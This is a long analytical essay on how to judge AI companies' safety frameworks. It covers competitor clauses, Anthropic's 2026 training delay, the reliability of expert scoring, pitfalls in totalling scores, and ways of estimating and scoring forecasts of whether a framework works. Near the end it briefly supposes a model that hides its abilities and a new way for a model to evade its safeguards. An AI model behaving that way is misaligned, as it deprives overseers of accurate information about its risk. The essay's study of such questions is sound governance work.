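OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three that were in force in 2025. It applies only after a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also publicly announce that it is using the clause. Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the measures might depend on what others did.

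All these clauses share a weakness. A company that considers only how much risk it adds to what rivals already create can nearly always conclude that it adds little. Suppose five companies would each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe a year by releasing an unsafe model. If four have already done so, the total risk is about 7.8%, and the fifth would raise it to 9.6%. Each company can truthfully call its own share small, but together they create almost five times the risk that any one of them would create alone. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival reduces this problem, but its standard still falls when the rival's does.

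Some company has to go first, however, and the old clauses let a company lower its protections only if it could point to another that had crossed the threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's current policy lets it cross first.

### An expensive act that nobody had promised

On November 30, 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and would last at least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic was still not satisfied. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had caused the delay.

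News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six-week delay to the model's release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes a training delay separate from a pause that Anthropic had already placed on general releases until it improved its filters against misuse. The company was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones.

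Anthropic's current policy requires a delay only if the company is clearly ahead or its relevant rivals have all shown that they are safe, and Amodei did not attribute this delay to either rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral. This makes the delay more informative in one respect, because a company that makes a sacrifice it isn't obliged to make gives evidence about V, the value it places on safety for its own sake. Karnofsky had not expected any leading company to slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy, and although Anthropic did slow down, its policy was apparently not the reason.

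The cost of the delay is less certain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which is hard to reconcile with a heavy commercial loss. They may have risen for another reason. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Outsiders also have only the company's word that training would otherwise have started in November.

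Anthropic had other reasons to slow down. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. In the weeks before the announcement, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters and a coalition had declared the company unsafe. Amodei also wanted Congress to regulate the industry, and a company that has just slowed down is a more convincing advocate for regulation. He writes in his essay that visible caution also helps Anthropic recruit, because people choose to work there for its safety practices, and that rival companies then become interested in copying those practices.

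The delay is still evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety, but these motives make it weaker evidence. Suppose a company willing to make large sacrifices for safety would have announced such a delay with a probability of 60%, and one concerned mainly with its reputation with a probability of 30%. An observer who had thought the two kinds of company equally likely should now put the first at 67%. That is a meaningful but modest increase from 50%, and the 60% and 30% figures are guesses.

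It is even harder to infer how Anthropic would behave if safety required a year's delay, or if a rival were about to overtake it. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, but six weeks may not qualify. The old commitment was also much more demanding in principle, because it tied the length of a pause to the safeguards. In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether it is satisfied, and it has announced no test that others could use to challenge its decision.

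Anthropic's wording would have been a poor guide for someone judging its framework in advance. The company gave up its explicit promise before it came due, then slowed down without one. A reader in 2025 would have expected a pause under conditions that no longer apply, and the wording since February 2026 gave little reason to expect the delay in November. An assessor may learn more from what a company has already given up for safety than from how strongly its commitments are worded, provided the sacrifice was large enough to hurt and outsiders can verify it.

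Amodei now wants the law to require some of what Anthropic would not promise to do alone. One of the proposals Ortutay reports would bar a developer from training or deploying a model above a set level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match. GovAI had argued in March that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push for stronger regulation. If a rule applied to every leading developer, a company would have much less to lose by pausing, because rivals in the same position would have to pause too. The rule would still need penalties far above SB 53's $1 million, and someone other than the company to decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

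## How reliable are experts when they score proposals and organisations?

Every grade for a safety framework depends on judgement, and the graders have not shown how closely a second, independent grader would agree with them. Researchers have tested expert judgement much more thoroughly in science funding, academic publishing and the rating of listed companies.

Studies of expert scoring usually measure predictive validity, which is whether scores match later results, and inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent judges agree when they score the same thing. Judges can agree without predicting anything. For example, two people who graded frameworks by page count would agree perfectly, but their grades would probably not predict which company will keep its promises. If judges disagree widely, however, most of them cannot be predicting well.

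### Do judges agree about the same proposal?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the process that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses to review applications for medical research funding. They had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 real applications, with several reviewers for each. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, was zero.

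That result is less bad than it sounds, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. If applications are almost equally good, most of the variation in their scores comes from differences between reviewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that differences in quality contribute 3 units of variance to the scores and differences between reviewers contribute 2. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance due to quality, is then 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If only the best applications remain and their quality varies by just 0.3 units, it falls to 0.3 ÷ 2.3, or 0.13, although the reviewers are as good as before. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes this pattern in real data. Seven earlier studies, several of which used only the better applications, had found values between 0.00 and 0.50, while an analysis of the full range of applications found about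 0.6.

Most other figures lie between these extremes. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. An exception is the European Union's Marie Curie research grants, where *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement. This may be partly because the applications were generally strong. If nearly every proposal deserves about 90 out of 100, reviewers will give similar marks even if they can't tell which is best.

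The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently its committees judge papers by giving some submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, did this with 170 of the 1,678 submissions. After a few withdrawals, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the remaining 166 papers, or 26%. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 10% of that year's submissions. They report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

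Both 2021 figures describe the same result. If each committee accepts 23 of 100 papers and the two disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is about half its list. Committees that picked 23 papers at random would have disagreed on about 35, so the reviewers did better than chance, but a paper's acceptance still depended heavily on which committee reviewed it.

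Experts agree more easily on which proposals are weak than on which are strong. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap comes from the funding cut-off. Reviewers scored from 1 (best) to 5, and only scores below 2 counted as fundable, so scores of 1 and 2 counted as a disagreement but scores of 3 and 4 did not. Pairs with more relevant expertise agreed no more often than other pairs.

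Choosing different reviewers may not help much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects.

### Do the scores predict results?

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The relationship remained after Li and Agha allowed for each scientist's earlier publications, grants and institution, which suggests that reviewers were not simply favouring famous scientists, who get cited anyway.

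Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20% of applications, because the NIH now funds so few applications that those with worse scores have little chance. Within this group, the scores hardly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. *Research Funding* describes the scores as scarcely better than chance at predicting productivity.

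The two results are compatible, because narrowing the range of scores weakens any correlation. If r is the correlation across all applications, and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full one, the correlation in the narrower group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the best fifth of a bell-shaped distribution, u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 across all applications would fall to about 0.2 among the best fifth, and the share of variation explained from 16% to 4%. Reviewers who are fairly good at telling strong applications from weak ones could therefore still be almost useless for ranking the strong ones.

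Li and Agha also studied only funded grants, so the scores may predict better across all applicants than they found. This is hard to check because most rejected projects are never carried out in the form the reviewers saw. Rejected conference papers are easier to follow, since many appear elsewhere. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that their conference had rejected in 2014. Higher scores correlated with more citations among these papers, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

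The twelve published frameworks range from detailed policies to very thin ones, so they resemble a full pool of applications more than a shortlist. Graders can probably tell the detailed policies from the thin ones. But people are most interested in how the few leading developers compare, and reviewers elsewhere have found that kind of comparison hardest.

### Rating whole companies

Investors buy ratings of how companies handle environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Like a grade for a safety framework, an ESG rating combines many indicators into one figure for a quality that nobody can observe directly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ESG ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from the main agencies correlate at more than 0.9, but those agencies all estimate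 the same fairly well-defined event, a failure to repay.

Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it. For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in scope, such as whether to count lobbying, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights for 6%. The researchers also found signs of a halo effect, in which an agency that liked a company overall tended to mark it higher in each category.

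For AI frameworks, this suggests arguing less about weights and more about what counts as evidence for each criterion. But the 6% is an average over hundreds of companies, and weights can still decide the order of two companies with scores as close as Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The finding is also another reason to discount the agreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, because sharing indicators removed most differences in scope and probably some in measurement.

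*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested whether commercial ratings of corporate governance from several firms predicted outcomes that good governance should improve, including corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits and later profits. The ratings predicted these outcomes far too weakly to support the rating firms' claims. The best performer, a score built with a statistical model from companies' accounts and other data, had modest success.

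This is probably the closest precedent for grading a framework, because raters mostly counted visible arrangements such as independent directors and voting rules. A board can have all of these and still fail to question its chief executive. Governance may still matter despite this result. Good arrangements may differ from company to company, in which case a single checklist would miss them.

### Judging AI safety research

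In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well experts agree about AI safety research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four of the researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The four worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Discussion can create a false impression of agreement. Earlier work cited in the Marie Curie study found that discussion brings panel members closer together without making the final score more reliable, because a different panel may settle on a different view. Baig and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had not taken part in the discussion, where random choices would agree half the time.

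| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

After discussion, agreement improved only where researchers described themselves as strongly confident, which was the case in 65 of the 353 comparisons. A plausible explanation is that talking to a colleague taught people which of their opinions they could defend.

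Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with these choices 77% of the time. This estimate compares scores from separate researchers, because different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures overstate how well experts would agree on a typical pair, because these pairs were selected for being clear.

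Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading and preparation could fix these. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Graders of safety frameworks face these last two problems as well, and they can't find out how a future model will behave by reading more carefully.

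AI models did worse than the researchers, with accuracy ranging from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but only narrowly above chance. The test was small enough that all the other models' results could have come from guessing. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

The comparison slightly favours the researchers, because they could discuss their views and the models could not. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Even so, an AI grader would probably be a poor substitute for a second expert in judging whether a commitment would be enough. TASTE did not cover simpler tasks, such as checking whether a framework contains a particular commitment.

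TASTE measures only agreement between experts, because nobody carried out the projects to find out which were better. Experts who agree may still be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites research in which judgements of ideas often reversed once people had put the ideas into practice.

### How a total score can mislead

Adding up scores creates further problems, even when judges agree on every item.

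A criterion's influence on a ranking depends on how widely its marks are spread as well as on its weight. A criterion on which every company gets the same mark cannot affect the order, whatever its weight, while one with widely spread marks can dominate. SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, but the companies' governance scores have a standard deviation of 12.6 points, against 7.2 for risk analysis and evaluation. Governance therefore has about 1.7 times as much influence on how far apart the companies end up. A grader who wants the dimensions to have equal influence has to rescale them to the same spread first, and others could dispute that choice too.

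Grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. To add them up, a grader has to assign them numbers, and the ranking can depend on which numbers the grader picks. Suppose that, on SaferAI's seven-level scale, one framework scores 10%, 10% and 25% on three criteria, and another scores 0%, 0% and 50%. The second wins by 50 points to 45. If the judgements stayed the same but the levels were numbered from 0 to 6, so that 10% became 1, 25% became 2 and 50% became 3, the first would win by 4 to 3.

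A total score can also hide a failure on something essential, which is a good reason for the rubric by Alaga and colleagues to have no overall grade. It is reasonable to let a strength in one part offset a weakness in another only when the parts can substitute for each other, as two separate filters against the same misuse partly can. The four conditions cannot substitute for each other, because all of them must be met.

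Ranking frameworks by their lowest score solves that problem but makes grading errors more damaging. Suppose a framework deserves a 6 on all four conditions, and the grader is equally likely to give each one a 4 or an 8. The lowest score will be 4 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, so a sound framework will nearly always look weak. A grader who relies on the lowest score should have someone else score that condition too before drawing a conclusion.

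Polished writing can raise scores on criteria that have nothing to do with writing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI-written research proposals with recent human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed, so these experts did judge presentation separately from likely success. A grader who doesn't will score a fluent document slightly too high on every criterion, and these errors add up because they all raise the score. Good writing is also weaker evidence of effort than it used to be, because AI can produce it easily.

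Publishing a rubric changes what it measures. Before companies know the criteria, a framework that names a risk committee or promises an annual audit may be a sign that the company takes risk seriously. Once they know the criteria, a company that wants a better score will start with the changes that earn the most marks for the least effort, usually by adding a sentence that changes little about how it works. Two graders will still agree that the sentence is there, so reliability can stay high, or even rise, while predictive validity falls.

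The models in TASTE made a related mistake. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the models focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Human graders can make the same mistake if they reward a framework for covering every heading in the rubric.

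A secret rubric would still be no better, because companies could neither learn from it nor challenge it. Graders can reduce the problem by giving marks for evidence that takes effort to produce, such as the results of an exercise, rather than for a company's statement that it will hold one.

### How far to discount a published score

A very high score is usually partly deserved and partly lucky. The same grader on another day, or a different grader, would probably have given something closer to the average. The American statistician Truman Kelley worked out in the 1920s how large a correction to make:

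estimate = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

The best estimate is the score itself when reliability is 1, and the mean for everyone when reliability is 0, because the scores then carry no information. For values in between, the best estimate lies between the score and the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves each score part of the way towards the mean.

The average of SaferAI's twelve overall scores is 19.1%. Nobody knows their reliability, so the table tries three values.

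| Company | Published score | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 31.0% | 26.5% | 23.6% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 30.2% | 26.0% | 23.3% |
| G42 | 24% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 20.6% |
| Meta | 21% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 19.4% |
| xAI | 16% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 15.8% |

Anthropic's score is 14.9 points above the mean of 19.1%. At a reliability of 0.5, the formula keeps half of that difference, which gives an estimate of about 26.5%. The formula pulls every score towards the mean by the same proportion, so the companies stay in the same order while the gaps between them shrink. Anthropic's 14-point lead over Google DeepMind falls to 7 points at a reliability of 0.5 and to about 4 at 0.3.

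If the errors follow a bell curve, the same assumptions also give the chance that one company really is ahead of another. The chance that Anthropic is ahead of Google DeepMind is 99% at a reliability of 0.8, 89% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.3. The chance that Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind is 57%, 53% and 52% at the same reliabilities, which is close to a coin toss. A reader can reasonably rely on the first comparison but not the second.

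The best available clue to reliability comes from the study of the White House commitments, in which two researchers agreed on 76% of their yes-or-no decisions. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so they achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over chance (26 ÷ 50 = 0.52). A total over many items should be more reliable than a single decision because some of the errors cancel out, but SaferAI's graders chose between seven levels instead of two. A reliability between 0.5 and 0.8 seems plausible for the overall scores, but this is a guess. SaferAI could measure it by having a second team grade the frameworks from scratch.

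The adjusted score also depends on the comparison group. Shrinking Anthropic's score towards the average of all twelve companies treats it as a typical member of that group, and gives 26.5% at a reliability of 0.5. Shrinking it towards the five leading developers' average of 24.8% would give 29.4% at the same reliability. Forecasters of construction costs face the same difficulty when they choose a reference class. A narrower group is more relevant, but an average of five companies is less certain, and reliability within the group would probably be lower because its members differ less.

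Even a perfect correction recovers only the average score that many similar graders would give. To forecast conduct, a reader would need the correlation between scores and later conduct, which nobody has measured for AI frameworks. If that correlation were 0.3, Anthropic's score, which is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, would predict conduct only about 0.5 standard deviations above average (1.8 × 0.3). The correlation cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so a reliability of 0.5 would cap it at about 0.71.

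Averaging the scores of several independent graders makes the result more reliable. If one grader has a reliability of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Seven graders with a reliability of 0.3 each would reach 0.75 together, and twenty would reach 0.90, which supports Alaga and colleagues' suggestion to survey more than 20 experts. The graders have to score separately, because if they confer first, they may copy one another's mistakes. Adding graders also does not remove an error they all share. If all twenty give too much credit for a well-written promise, their average will be reliable but still too high.

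## Can the chance that a framework will work be estimated at all?

A government deciding how far to rely on a company's framework would want to know how likely it is to work, which the published grades don't estimate. The four conditions suggest a way to calculate this:

P(framework works) = P(promise still in force) × P(threshold recognised in time) × P(company does what it said) × P(that is enough)

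Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Defined this way, the formula is always correct, but the probabilities are hard to estimate.

### A worked example

All the probabilities and ranges in this table are invented.

| Condition | Probability | Plausible range | Overall result across that range | Overall result if this condition were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
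| Promise still in force | 70% | 50–85% | 17–29% | 34% |
| Threshold recognised in time | 80% | 65–90% | 19–27% | 30% |
| Company does what it said | 85% | 70–95% | 20–27% | 28% |
| That is enough | 50% | 10–90% | 5–43% | 48% |

The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.5, or about 24%. Halving any one of the four factors would halve the result, so the formula gives them equal weight. In this example, the fourth matters most because it is the lowest and the least certain. No other factor in the table could raise the result above 34% or lower it below 17%.

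A company can meet the first condition even if it rewrites a promise, as long as the new version is at least as strong. The 70% could therefore combine a 40% chance that the original wording survives with a 30% chance of such a replacement. An assessor who treated every rewrite as a failure would use 40%, get an overall result of 14%, and penalise companies for improving their frameworks.

Forecasters have already had to deal with frameworks changing. Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling* is a play-money prediction market about the company's 2023 promises. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic changed them, the market's creator answered that commitments roughly "strictly stronger" than the old ones would resolve the question as Yes, and a mixture of changes would resolve it as No. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to judge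 which text is stronger. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it called the change a minor revision.

The conditions are also correlated. Suppose half of all companies are conscientious and have a 90% chance of meeting each of the first three conditions, while the other half have a 50% chance. An assessor who can't tell them apart would give each condition a 70% chance and multiply these to get 34%. But a company that has kept its promise in force is more likely to be conscientious, so the second and third probabilities should rise to 76% and 81%, which makes the chance of meeting all three 43%.

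Sometimes the adjustment goes the other way. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure created by Anthropic's old promise to pause, keeping a promise in force that would be hard to honour makes a company less likely to recognise the threshold in time.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages and multiplies their probabilities until the event looks very unlikely. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two was still 25% by Silver's figures, but 74% according to prediction markets.

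Yudkowsky blames three errors, all of which could affect an estimate for a safety framework. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for the success of earlier ones, they forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. A company might slow down without having promised to, as Anthropic did in November 2026, so the formula gives the chance that the framework works as written, not the chance that nothing goes wrong. An assessor could also split "that is enough" into four safeguards and give each 80%, which multiplies to 41%. With eight safeguards it would be 17%, even if some of them were backups for others.

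Yudkowsky had criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimates on another subject. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and wanted to see more examples before calling the approach a fallacy. He has a point, since the errors in Yudkowsky's examples come from people choosing bad inputs rather than from multiplying them.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave the first five of six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith knew of the biases and tried to counter them by rewriting the argument with fewer premises and by stating it in terms of things going well. But using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. The estimate was also unstable, rising to more than 10% by May 2022, after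 the report was made public in April 2021.

### Which past cases could supply the numbers?

An assessor can take a probability from a group of similar past cases, but any promise belongs to many groups, and each may have a different success rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, Anthropic's promise to monitor its own AI development is a corporate pledge, a security project, and a commitment by a company that has rewritten its policy eight times. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those based on personal belief, so an assessor can't escape it by relying on judgement instead of statistics.

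| Past cases | Who writes the plan? | Can the author rewrite it? | Is failure visible? | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Sponsors who want approval | Yes, but the approved budget stays on record | Yes, in the final cost | 2,062 transport projects |
| Emergency plans | Governments, banks and operators | Yes, often with a regulator's approval | Only in an emergency | 195 countries in one pandemic, but few bank failures or oil spills |
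| Corporate climate targets | The company | Yes, or it can stop reporting | Often not | 1,041 companies |
| White House AI commitments | Companies and the government | Not alone | Only if the company discloses it | 16 companies |
| AI safety frameworks | The company | Yes | Partly | 12 companies |

The groups most like safety frameworks are the smallest. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in construction. A study of 52 projects found that matching projects on more features made forecasts more accurate but left too few cases for reliable results. Other researchers have tried giving more weight to the most similar cases instead of excluding the rest. This would suit AI companies, though someone would have to choose the weights.

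No single group of cases can supply all four probabilities. Corporate climate targets are the best large source of evidence on whether a promise survives, because almost a third of the companies that set them stopped reporting on them. Climate targets and the White House commitments also offer some evidence on whether companies act, and megaprojects can help to estimate delays.

There is little evidence for estimating the chance that a developer will recognise a threshold in time. The Nimrod inquiry and the warning that OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face break-in show how organisations miss danger, but people studied both cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often organisations miss it. Emergency plans, such as those for oil spills, are the closest comparison for judging whether the safeguards would be enough, but a filter against bioweapons has little in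 common with equipment for skimming oil.

The frameworks' own record would be the most relevant source, but it is thin. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and there are no standardised external audits.

### Combining a base rate with a short record

Anthropic met five of the first seven goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, or 71%. Seven cases are too few to rely on, but ignoring them would waste the most direct evidence available. A beta-binomial update combines such a record with a base rate from elsewhere:

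estimate = (weight × base rate + promises kept) ÷ (weight + promises observed)

The weight is how many observed promises the base rate counts for. Suppose an assessor uses the 61% of companies that met their climate targets as the base rate and gives it a weight of 10. The assessor then starts as if Anthropic had already kept 6.1 promises out of 10. Adding the five goals it met out of seven gives 11.1 out of 17, or 65%. The estimate is still rough, with a 95% range from about 40% to 85%.

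Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study that started from a reference class and then combined it with a model of the particular project. The combined forecast had smaller errors than either the class or the model alone, though the test used simulated decisions instead of real projects.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the group. The last column is for a hypothetical record ten times as long with the same success rate.

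| Source of the base rate | Base rate | 5 of 7 goals met, weight 10 | 5 of 7 goals met, weight 50 | 50 of 70 goals met, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport projects within budget | 14% | 38% | 21% | 64% |
| White House indicators met | 53% | 61% | 55% | 69% |
| Climate targets met | 61% | 65% | 62% | 70% |
| Norwegian state projects within their limit | 80% | 76% | 79% | 73% |

With a weight of 10, the choice of group moves the estimate by almost 40 points when there are only seven goals, but would move it by fewer than 10 points if there were 70. The choice therefore matters less as companies build up a record.

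The weight should reflect how much companies within the group differ. For the climate targets, a weight of 10 corresponds to a typical difference of about 15 percentage points between a company's true success rate and the average, and a weight of 50 corresponds to about 7. A large sample doesn't justify a large weight, because data on 1,041 companies make the average more precise without making Anthropic any more like those companies.

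The choice of track record matters as much as the choice of group. Several of the seven goals were easy to meet, such as writing an internal report. An assessor could instead use the six promises from Anthropic's main policy that had come due or that the company had changed before they were due. Anthropic kept only one of these on time and as written. If the assessor starts from the same 61% with a weight of 10, the estimate becomes 7.1 out of 16, or 44%. The second record is closer to the behaviour at issue when a promise would delay a model, though neither estimate is the true probability.

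### Is a number worse than no number?

The best argument against this exercise is that it expresses ignorance as a percentage. In the worked example, the chance that the safeguards are enough could be anything from 10% to 90%, so the result of 24% is largely a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet. Cantarelli and colleagues report that critics of reference class forecasting argue past cases can help only with risks that appear in past data, not with surprises that nobody could have listed. A new way for a model to evade its safeguards would be such a surprise.

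People also tend to repeat a percentage without its caveats, as they did with the United States' first place in the Global Health Security Index. A company whose framework was given an 80% chance of working would have a strong incentive to advertise the figure and leave out the assumptions.

The claim that AI is too unusual to compare with anything should arouse suspicion, because planners of large projects say much the same about their own work, which Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias. AI models may be new, but companies have long had to choose between keeping a public promise and selling a profitable product. Such comparisons have limits, though. One construction study found that reference class forecasting beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

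An assessor can also estimate how the company will behave without claiming to know whether its safeguards would be enough. In the example, the first three probabilities multiply to 48%. The fourth can't exceed 100%, so the framework's chance of working is at most 48%. Even perfect safeguards would therefore leave it more likely to fail than to work. This upper limit depends mainly on the company's conduct, though a model that hides its abilities could lower it too.

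Carlsmith defends using numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" make it hard for people to tell whether they disagree. In its roadmap, for example, Anthropic called it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. One reader could take "plausible" to mean 10% and another 60%, and no later event could show that the company had been wrong.

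The objections hold against a single overall estimate of the chance that a framework will work, but they are much weaker against separate estimates of what a company will do by a certain date. An assessor can publish each of these with a range and eventually check it against what the company did.

### Testing the assessors

After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice how often his cynicism proved right. In a LessWrong discussion of the withdrawal, started by Mowshowitz, a reader was willing to give him credit but asked where he had said in advance that the policy was empty. Yudkowsky could have answered by pointing to a dated forecast with a probability, if he had published one.

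The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier rule. The score is the squared difference between the probability the assessor gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Under this rule, assessors get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 70% chance that a company will publish a report on time. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25.

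A few forecasts of this kind already exist. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Respondents were asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk level? | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
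| Biological, chemical and similar weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the question on weapons. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts, but also overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report a higher risk. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), nine forecasters gave the same event a 40% chance, which was also too low.

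Other forecasts concerned Anthropic or the leading companies as a group:

- Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* stood at 53% at one point. It resolved as Yes on May 23, 2025, the day after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so that forecast scores 0.22.
- On the market about Anthropic's 2023 security promises, traders gave a pause of at least a month a 21% chance and later 11%. The market's own rule points to No, because version 3.0 was not strictly stronger.
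- Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* stood at 4% for an announcement before 2026. Anthropic's delay of its next model came eleven months too late to count.

These scores are hard to compare, because a forecast made a week before an event is much easier than one made a year before. A fair comparison would require every assessor to answer the same questions on the same day.

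The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. The persuasion question became void because OpenAI rewrote its framework, so question writers need to set a rule for such changes in advance. *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, cites odds of 37% that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system that year. By then, Anthropic had been using ASL-3 safeguards for months. The low odds probably reflected the difference between using the safeguards as a precaution and announcing that a model had reached ASL-3.

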